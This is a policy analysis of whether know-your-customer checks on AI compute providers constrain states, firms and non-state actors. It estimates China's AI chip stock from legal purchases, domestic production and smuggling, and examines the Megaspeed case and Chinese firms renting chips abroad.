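# How Far Know-Your-Customer Checks on Computing Power Constrain States, Firms and Non-State Actors

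## What compute KYC checks, and who can do without a provider

Companies train and run AI models in data centers that hold thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the computing power of these chips. A developer can buy its own chips or rent compute over a network from a compute provider. Providers include cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and smaller data-center operators such as CoreWeave.

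Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where they require banks to identify their clients. Compute KYC similarly requires compute providers to identify their customers and those customers' owners, keep records, and report some customers to the government or turn them away. Supporters hope this would let governments learn who is training the most capable models and deny some actors access to the chips needed to train them.

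A compute provider can check only its own customers. KYC checks therefore don't reach actors who own enough chips, or whose plans need so little compute that a desktop computer would do.

### The steps of the check

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed the design that later papers cite. They modelled it on US banking law, which requires banks to identify their clients, assess the risks they pose, examine the risky ones more closely, find out who ultimately owns client companies, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Because the duty applied to transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice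 called structuring. Egan and Heim expect customers to do the same with compute.

Their scheme would leave most cloud customers alone. It starts at a threshold, a total number of arithmetic operations high enough to catch only the developers of the most capable models. For a customer on course to cross it, the provider would do the following:

1. Identify the company: its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors, senior managers and board.
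2. Identify the people behind it. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it, and the provider would take each one's name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity-document number.
3. Verify these answers against government registries, at home and abroad, and compare the names with US sanctions lists and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US exporters may not supply with controlled goods unless they have a licence.
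4. Ask what the compute is for and, if the customer means to sublet it, to whom.
5. Watch how many chip-hours the customer uses. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without having passed the check loses access.
6. Keep records of whom it served and whom it refused, and report any customer that fits a high-risk profile drawn up by the government.

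That profile could extend well beyond the official lists. Egan and Heim suggest it cover companies whose owners or board members have strong ties to a country of concern, whose managers hold posts at research institutions there, or whose data flows there in bulk. It would also cover customers whose money comes from an unclear source or who request far more compute than today's best models took to train.

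Most of these checks are routine. A company has usually given its bank most of the same documents already, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars goes through a sales team anyway. Compute providers, like banks, have the most difficulty with customers who lie.

### Identifying a customer does not stop it

Those steps alone do not deny compute to a customer who answers truthfully. That requires a separate rule on whom to refuse. Without one, a provider could establish beyond doubt that its customer is a foreign army's research institute and still be free to serve it.

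Egan and Heim separate KYC checks from the rules on whom to refuse. For refusals, they would amend the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, so that no provider could sell above-threshold compute to an organisation on the Entity List without a licence. They opposed refusing whole countries. Heim and Egan (2023) set out their reasons in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. They argued that a blanket ban would take business away from US providers, push China to build its own capacity and send customers to countries with laxer rules. They preferred to watch first and cut off access if a serious danger appeared.

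US policy has since moved from identifying customers towards refusing them. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule on verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centers that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

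Identification and refusal can also operate separately. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that a government may order a cut-off based on intelligence that no document check would have found. A provider that catches a customer breaking a rule may only stop one job or reduce the customer's allowance. The number of verified customers is therefore a poor measure of how far the check constrains anyone. But a refusal rule is ineffective without decent identification, because a provider cannot refuse a listed company that it mistakes for another customer.

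### From chips to training runs

How much an actor has to rent depends on what it wants to do, and for training a model the sum is simple. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula that a provider would use to work out a customer's total:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

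Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always below 100%, partly because chips wait for data from one another.

Take the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022 and that still serves as the yardstick. It has 528 tensor cores, the units that do the bulk of AI arithmetic. Each performs 1,024 operations per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which according to the technical note *peak FLOPS* makes about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. (Nvidia also quotes a figure twice as high. It applies when two of every four values are zero, and the chip does no more arithmetic in that case.)

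Now suppose a developer wants a training run of 10^26 FLOP. That was the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The developer has 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and reaches 40% utilisation. One H100 then contributes

989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

and 10^26 divided by 3.1 × 10^21 is about 32,000 chips. Heim and Egan worked the same sum for 60 days and got at least 48,000, which is the same amount of work in less time. Either way it comes to roughly 70 million chip-hours. At the $5 an hour that they assumed in 2023, the bill is about $350 million.

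A change in any term of the formula can be offset by changing another. With 8,000 chips, the run takes a year instead of three months. A run a hundredth of the size needs about 325 chips for 90 days, an order worth a few million dollars that a large provider would not find unusual. Developers also experiment before the final run, which raises the total. Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times the compute of the training itself.

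H100-equivalents measure a mixed stock of chips by the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of large computing clusters, calculates the figure by dividing a machine's peak speed by an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. By this method Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with 37,632 AMD chips, comes to 7,283 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that the number gives only a rough sense of size. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reports a count of more than 15 million H100-equivalents for the world's AI chips. The 32,000 chips in the example are about 0.2% of that total.

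US export rules measure computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

Rules can set limits in either FLOP or TPP. FLOP measures a total that builds up over weeks, so a FLOP threshold suits rules about training runs. TPP measures speed, so a TPP limit caps what a customer can use at any one moment, and the provider can apply it from the first day of the contract. Heim and colleagues want providers to track both because a customer could do a third of a training run with one provider, save the partly trained model and continue with the next. Each provider could then detect that the customer was computing at the speed of a very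 large run, even though none would record a total above the threshold.

### What a provider can shut off, and what it can see

Heim and Egan argue for controlling rented compute by comparing it with chip exports. An exporter has some control over who first buys a chip, almost none over who buys it next, and none over how it is used afterwards. Shipments too small to raise concern can add up to one big cluster. If the government later changes its mind, it can punish the people involved, but the chips stay where they are. A provider that sells computing by the hour keeps the hardware and can end the service at any time.

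The contrast has narrowed a little since 2023. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's position from the time it takes to answer trusted servers. This would help to find a diverted chip, but not to recover it. Cutting off a cloud tenant prevents only future use, so a customer that has already trained a model and copied it to its own machines keeps the model.

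A provider knows much more about how much computing a customer uses than about what the customer uses it for. It bills for usage, so it records which chips the customer used, how many, and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues judge these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. The provider normally cannot see the customer's code or data. This is by design, since businesses would be unlikely to put their secrets on someone else's computers otherwise. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. Providers can therefore do little to verify a customer's stated purpose.

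Indirect signs can partly reveal what a customer is running. During training, thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data with one another but send little outside the cluster. A cluster that serves a finished model to the public constantly sends small answers to many addresses, and is less busy at night. Researchers have trained classifiers on such signals, and one group used a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing center to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial cloud offers, and an error rate of 5% may be far too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer with something to hide can also disguise the job, though this slows it down somewhat. Even a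 flawless classifier would only tell training from other work, so it could not show whether a project was meant to produce vaccines or weapons.

KYC works less well for inference, the running of a finished model. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme. Training involves a few large customers who commit to long jobs, whereas inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), involves large numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs. A provider might still look for customers with abnormally heavy inference use, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) casts doubt on whether misuse, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, takes enough compute to stand out.

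### Three questions to ask of any actor

A check constrains an actor when it changes what the actor can do, rather than just recording or inconveniencing it. Whether compute KYC does this depends on how much compute the actor needs for its aim, whether it can get that much from chips it owns, and, if it has to rent, whether it can do so under another name.

Actors often need less compute than one would think. The 32,000 chips above are for training a very large model from scratch, which many aims don't require. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and so use a model that someone else has already paid to train. Egan and Heim concede that some specialised models raise worries about biochemical weapons or cyberattacks even though training them didn't take massive compute, and they leave those models to other safeguards. Avellar and Grunewald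 similarly concede this about some of the most worrying uses, including weapons of mass destruction. Changing the threshold won't close this gap, because a threshold low enough to catch such work would also cover a huge number of ordinary customers and would still miss anyone with a few good chips at home.

Owning the hardware matters most for the largest actors. Some of the biggest technology companies, such as Meta, mainly use their own data centers and have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues would therefore treat a company's internal use like a customer's. That works for companies under the jurisdiction of the government that makes the rule, but not for a foreign state that owns its chips. Such a state cannot easily hide a very large data center because of its size and power use, but other governments can detect the site without being able to check how it is used. The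 state also may not need one huge site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that new training methods could let developers spread a frontier-scale run over scattered hardware.

An actor can also both own chips and rent them. Heim and Egan raise the possibility that Chinese developers might rent compute abroad for many small jobs, each below any threshold, and so free their chips at home for large training runs. An actor with 90% of the compute it needs still depends on being able to rent the rest.

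The remaining way around the checks is disguise. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of the identity data that providers collect, including names, billing addresses and the internet addresses from which they log in. A better-funded actor can set up a shell company, or buy a real one whose ordinary business would explain a large order. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about checks on chip buyers, rate even an enhanced KYC check as only medium in effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated actor has ways around it. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business, because a moderately resourced adversary could defeat that check if it were used on its own. Their ratings are judgements rather than test results, but nothing in the record of bank KYC suggests that they are too harsh.

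Large orders are harder to disguise, however. In 2023, when chips were scarce, a customer who wanted more than 512 of them usually had to negotiate with the provider, and providers ask who is paying before they sign a contract for hundreds of millions of dollars. A false name that works for an order of eight chips probably won't work for one of 32,000. But a customer that one provider turns away can place smaller orders with several providers, or in several countries, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of KYC. Providers could share information to catch this, though US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other, and Egan and Heim would want official guidance on that first.

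Renting computing power abroad can be difficult, at least for large orders. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75% of the computing performance, China 15%, and all other countries about 10%. These shares are based on where the machines are located, regardless of who rents them. A provider in a third country may have no KYC duty under its own law, in which case the US government's main leverage is the provider's demand for American chips.

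## The Chinese state: chips made, bought, stockpiled and smuggled

Providers in third countries matter little to a government that has enough chips at home. At the end of 2025, China probably had chips equivalent to 1.8 to 2 million H100s within its borders. Companies appear to own most of them, but the state can draw on all of them. Beijing already decides which foreign chips Chinese companies may import.

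China got these chips by buying them legally, by making them (often from foreign parts it had stockpiled) and by smuggling them. The figure for legal purchases is fairly reliable, but the smuggling figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

### Legal purchases, and the chips waiting in Hong Kong

Until October 2022, Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's best chips. After that, Nvidia twice designed weaker chips to fit under the US limits, and the US government twice tightened the limits to cover them. Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before the first controls, about 237,000 A800s and H800s in the following year, and almost 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. With a few AMD chips, this comes to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, and Zakaria is 90% confident that the true figure lies between 395,000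 and 570,000. The range is so narrow because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts.

H20s make up nearly half of that total, and counting them in H100-equivalents understates their usefulness. An H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H200, but it moves data in and out of memory very fast, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one.

In January 2026 the United States eased its licensing policy for sales to China of better chips such as the H200, which does as much arithmetic as an H100 and has more memory. Officials had previously presumed that they would deny any licence to sell the H200 there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires them to consider each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory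 bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must also certify that the sale does not break the rules on military users, and list the remote users that the buyer expects to serve in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

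One condition is a form of compute KYC that requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers, so that organisations barred under US rules cannot use the chips remotely. Such a duty is especially unlikely to work in China, because a Chinese data center would have to refuse service to the Chinese army to comply with US Commerce Department rules. The Bureau reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it chooses, but it could hardly inspect usage logs in Shenzhen without Beijing's consent.

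Beijing held up the chips more than Washington did. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July he told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China's government restricted imports because it wanted its companies to depend less on US technology. It let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries in August. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most were to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's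 Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments by then, without explaining why.

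The figure of 600,000 is somewhat doubtful. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and very little had arrived before July. If that money had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that a university tender in October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $61,000. Even at $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000. So either the count is too high or it includes many chips that Nvidia had not yet booked as sold. If the count is right, the Hong Kong stock would add about a third to the compute on the mainland at the end of 2025, and Beijing would only have to approve its use and supply enough electricity.

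### Chinese chips and the foreign memory inside them

Zakaria estimates domestic production at about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made more than three quarters of this, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips. Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and several smaller designers made the rest. The estimate is based on the makers' stated performance, and it is unclear how much of that customers get in practice.

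Much of this production is only partly Chinese. An AI chip consists of one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply them with data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million logic dies for the Ascend 910B and shipped them to shell companies acting for Huawei, according to an estimate in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, reportedly had to throw away more than half of the comparable dies it made, against about a tenth at TSMC.

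Memory is now the tighter limit. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, and expects it to run out during 2026. To forecast Huawei's output for the year, it worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
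|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Old stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore makes under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumes much higher production but reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that 4 million Huawei chips in 2027 would still provide only 2% of Nvidia's computing power, because Nvidia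 is growing faster.

The 4% figure compares one year of Huawei's output with one year of Nvidia's worldwide sales, so it is a poor measure of what the Chinese state can do, though a good one of whether China is catching up. In absolute terms, 880,000 H100-equivalents is almost half of China's total stock at the end of 2025 and about 27 times the 32,000 chips needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days.

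But those chips are harder to use than Nvidia's. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it had to go back to Nvidia even though Huawei sent engineers to help. The software has improved since. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* cites a report that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of the training of its later V4 model, though perhaps not for the expensive first stage.

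### How to count smuggled chips

Nobody records how many chips are smuggled, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, was the first serious attempt. It estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The report modelled both shell companies that buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and real cloud companies in third countries that buy in bulk and send part of the hardware on to China.

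Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count through 2025. The reasoning is that every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and find a user in China, so one can estimate the flow at either end.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed the known allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, and reporters have questioned what happened to the chips bought by a Singaporean company, Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounted the list for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived. It then scaled up the result, assuming that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the total, and got a median of 530,000.

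The second estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's figure for the same period is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI also took its range for sales per dealer from CNAS. The assumption that a quarter of cases come to light is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A single new case can also shift the estimate substantially. When news of the Supermicro charges broke, ChinaTalk's median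 for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

Customs records provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on anyone being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a study summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This gap is consistent with exporters hiding shipments of AI servers from Malaysian customs and importers declaring them in China, where selling them is legal. In the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, hardware cost roughly $15,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, if all of it were AI servers. This estimate may well include some of the chips in the known cases, so adding it to the other figures could count those chips twice.

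*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the highest figure for restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. It draws partly on private data but also presents customs statistics, in which China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records exports to China. The gap arises partly because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it is first shipped, but it still shows that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may ship. The best evidence that many are AI servers is their price, which averages $350,000 to $450,000 each for those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia. Nanos, Patel and Sherman value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone.

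Comparing the 1.5 gigawatts with other estimates requires converting it into chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. A B200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws 1,000 watts and does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic. If chips use half of a data center's electricity (a rough assumption), 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.1 million H100s, or enough B200s to equal 1.7 million. If the 1.5 gigawatts refers to the chips alone, those numbers double. The lower numbers fit the other evidence better. At the same prices as before, $11 billion buys 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and adding that to Epoch AI's median through 2025 gives about 1.3 million. So the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates may not disagree much, since SemiAnalysis includes a further year, in which smuggling seems to have grown a lot.

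### Megaspeed, a compute provider under suspicion

Megaspeed presented itself as a compute provider. According to the CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia and had data centers in Malaysia, but three years earlier it had been an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's ownership through a network of companies and found owners who may have ties to China.

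The suspicion is based on a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number found at its sites. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing chips number about 50,000. Most are from the newer Blackwell generation, and their combined computing power equals that of about 111,000 H100s.

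US officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Officials then inspected the company, and the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, which the government confirmed in November 2026. Since February 2025, Singapore has been running its own inquiry into possible false declarations in server purchases.

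Megaspeed denies the smuggling claims and points to inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia, which it says found no evidence of illegal transfers. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Nvidia also said investigators had debunked the claims. Nvidia sold the hardware, so it is hardly a neutral party. Still, missing chips could be in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody catalogued, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a much larger claim, that 240,000 banned chips had moved to China with the help of Megaspeed's former chief executive, but no court has ruled on any of these allegations.

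Whatever its outcome, the Megaspeed case shows that compute KYC assumes the providers themselves are honest. If Megaspeed did pass chips on, it could have kept perfect records of every tenant in Malaysia while the diverted chips were elsewhere. Prosecutors describe something similar in the Supermicro case, where the front company allegedly had no room to store or use all the servers it ordered. Checking tenants' identities would not detect this kind of diversion, but counting the chips in the racks would.

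### Adding up the stock

The published totals look inconsistent mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, legal purchases | Bought from Nvidia and AMD since 2020 | 460,000 |
| ChinaTalk, domestic | Chips by Chinese designers | 904,000 |
| ChinaTalk, smuggled | Through 2025 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI, smuggled | Through 2025 | 660,000 |
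| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips, up to late 2026 | 1.1 to 1.7 million (converted from 1.5 GW) |
| Epoch AI, Huawei | Output in 2026 only | 880,000 |
| ChinaTalk, supply-side total | Includes 1.03 million rented abroad | 2.8 million |

The state's own stock excludes the rented chips in ChinaTalk's total, because a foreign provider can switch them off. That leaves 1.8 million chips. Using Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling raises the stock to 2 million, a third of it smuggled, which matches the share Epoch AI reports. ChinaTalk puts the world total at about 20 million, so China holds 9% or 10% of it. Epoch AI also estimated about 10%, using customs records and Chinese production. Stockpiled memory isn't counted separately because it is included once Huawei builds it into chips.

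ChinaTalk's second estimate, 2.8 million, is weaker confirmation of the first than it appears. In the companion article, Nick Corvino worked backwards from what Chinese users do with AI. He estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. He assumed that chips serving users sit idle 45% of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them. He then added 128,000 for training and divided the total by 20%, his guess for the share of China's chips that are working at any given moment.

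That last step seems to count idle time twice, since the 431,000 already includes idle chips. Dividing only the busy chips by 20% gives about 1.4 million. Corvino's total is also too sensitive to the 20% guess to confirm another estimate. As he acknowledges, it would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

These figures are for the end of 2025. Huawei's production and SemiAnalysis's trade figures for 2026 would together add about 1.5 million to the stock, so it may have nearly doubled that year.

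### What the army asks for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their purchase requests, which are surprisingly small. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a specific chip. The A100 appears in 177 of them and the H100 in 58. The largest contract, from the National University of Defense Technology, was for a cluster of 474 servers and was worth about $55 million. If each server held eight chips, as AI servers often do, the cluster would contain about 3,800 chips.

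Most requests are far smaller. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that one PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. A research institute under China's industry ministry awarded a contract for four A100s, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

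The military also rents chips, but from Chinese providers. Its logistics force, for example, signed a framework contract with Paratera for about $2.8 million of chip time. At $5 per chip per hour, that would keep 64 chips running for a year. Such a deal takes place entirely within China, so a provider in California or Singapore never deals with the customer.

These records may overstate or understate what the military obtained. A tender is only a request, and The Wire China points out that the documents do not show whether the controlled chips ever reached the military. WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, so the export controls did make buying harder. But the most secret programmes presumably don't issue public tenders, so the public requests may be a small part of the total.

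Corvino's estimate allows for some of what the tenders miss. He assigned 45,000 busy H100-equivalents to government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems combined, and said he was least confident in this number. China has 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras, and tracking people across them could take a great deal of computing. With the same allowance for idle time, 45,000 busy chips means about 82,000 installed, or 4% to 5% of the chips in China. If the true figure were ten times higher, the state would need 820,000, still less than half of the stock.

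China's stock of chips is also large enough, on paper, for the state to carry out a frontier training run, which is a more demanding test. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy less than 2% of the stock for 90 days. A run ten times larger would need about 320,000 H100s for the same time, or roughly 16% to 18% of the stock. In practice, China's chips are spread over dozens of developers and many incompatible types, and smuggled ones come without Nvidia's technical support. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The state would therefore have to gather good chips from several owners or accept a slower run. Corvino's 128,000 training chips could finish the larger run in about seven and a half months if used for nothing else.

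So the bypass argument is strong for the army, the intelligence services and even a single national training project, because a foreign provider's customer check would stop none of them.

### Enough for an army but not for an industry

The best reply to the bypass argument is that armies are not the main users of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly as many as there were in all of China at the end of 2025. China's stock also has to serve ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and everyone else.

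There are clear signs that chips are scarce in China. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company's allotment of Huawei chips was about 16,000, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly ten months on those chips alone. The price quoted on the mainland for an eight-chip H200 server tripled in the year to late October 2026. Companies that can't find chips at home have a strong reason to rent them abroad, where a customer check can affect them.

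McFaul and Bresnick extend this argument to the PLA. They found PLA units asking for systems built on DeepSeek's models to analyse flight paths, coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and practise cyberattacks. As far as they know, commercial labs, not the government, make China's most capable models. If a shortage of chips slows those labs, the PLA will eventually get worse models than it otherwise would.

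This seems right, but the effect is slow and indirect. It changes how good the army's models will be in a year or two, but doesn't affect the models the army already has, which a laboratory can run on 16 chips. The state could also put its own projects first, though that would leave fewer chips for commercial AI. A 90-day national training run of 10^27 FLOP would need two and a half times as many chips as Corvino thinks the whole country sets aside for training.

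## Chinese AI companies that rent chips abroad

Chinese companies that can't find enough chips at home can rent them in other countries, and US law allowed this until November 2026. According to Quartz (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States to companies headquartered in China or their subsidiaries. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, therefore needed a licence to buy Nvidia's newest chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but a non-Chinese operator there could buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance. President Biden's AI diffusion rule would have treated such leases as export violations, according to TechSpot, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025.

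The practice dates back to at least March 2023. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* relays a Financial Times report from that month that iFlytek, a voice-recognition company the US government blacklisted in 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips. Since then the deals have grown from a few servers to tens of thousands of chips.

### Why companies rent

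Chinese AI companies rent chips abroad mainly to get newer ones. The United States does not allow Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, to be sold to China. Even the older H200 needs a licence, and the number of chips each customer can buy is capped. King (2026) points out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renters faced no cap and could use Blackwells. Some were already negotiating to rent Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*.

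Renting chips abroad also costs much less than renting smuggled chips in China, though the best evidence for this is a disputed contract. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on financing documents. According to the documents, Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, agreed in August to rent 32 B300 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Bloomberg estimated that this was about 350% more than the going US rate. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with the servers' owner.

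Webull reports that the Tokyo company Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts for most of its first 15,000 Blackwell chips, largely with Tencent and for three years, which comes to about $3 per chip-hour. If the Qingyang servers held eight chips each and the contract also ran for three years, the price there was about $9.60 per chip-hour. Over five years it would be $5.80, still nearly double Datasection's price. Buying was also expensive, as the black-market price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million by early November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

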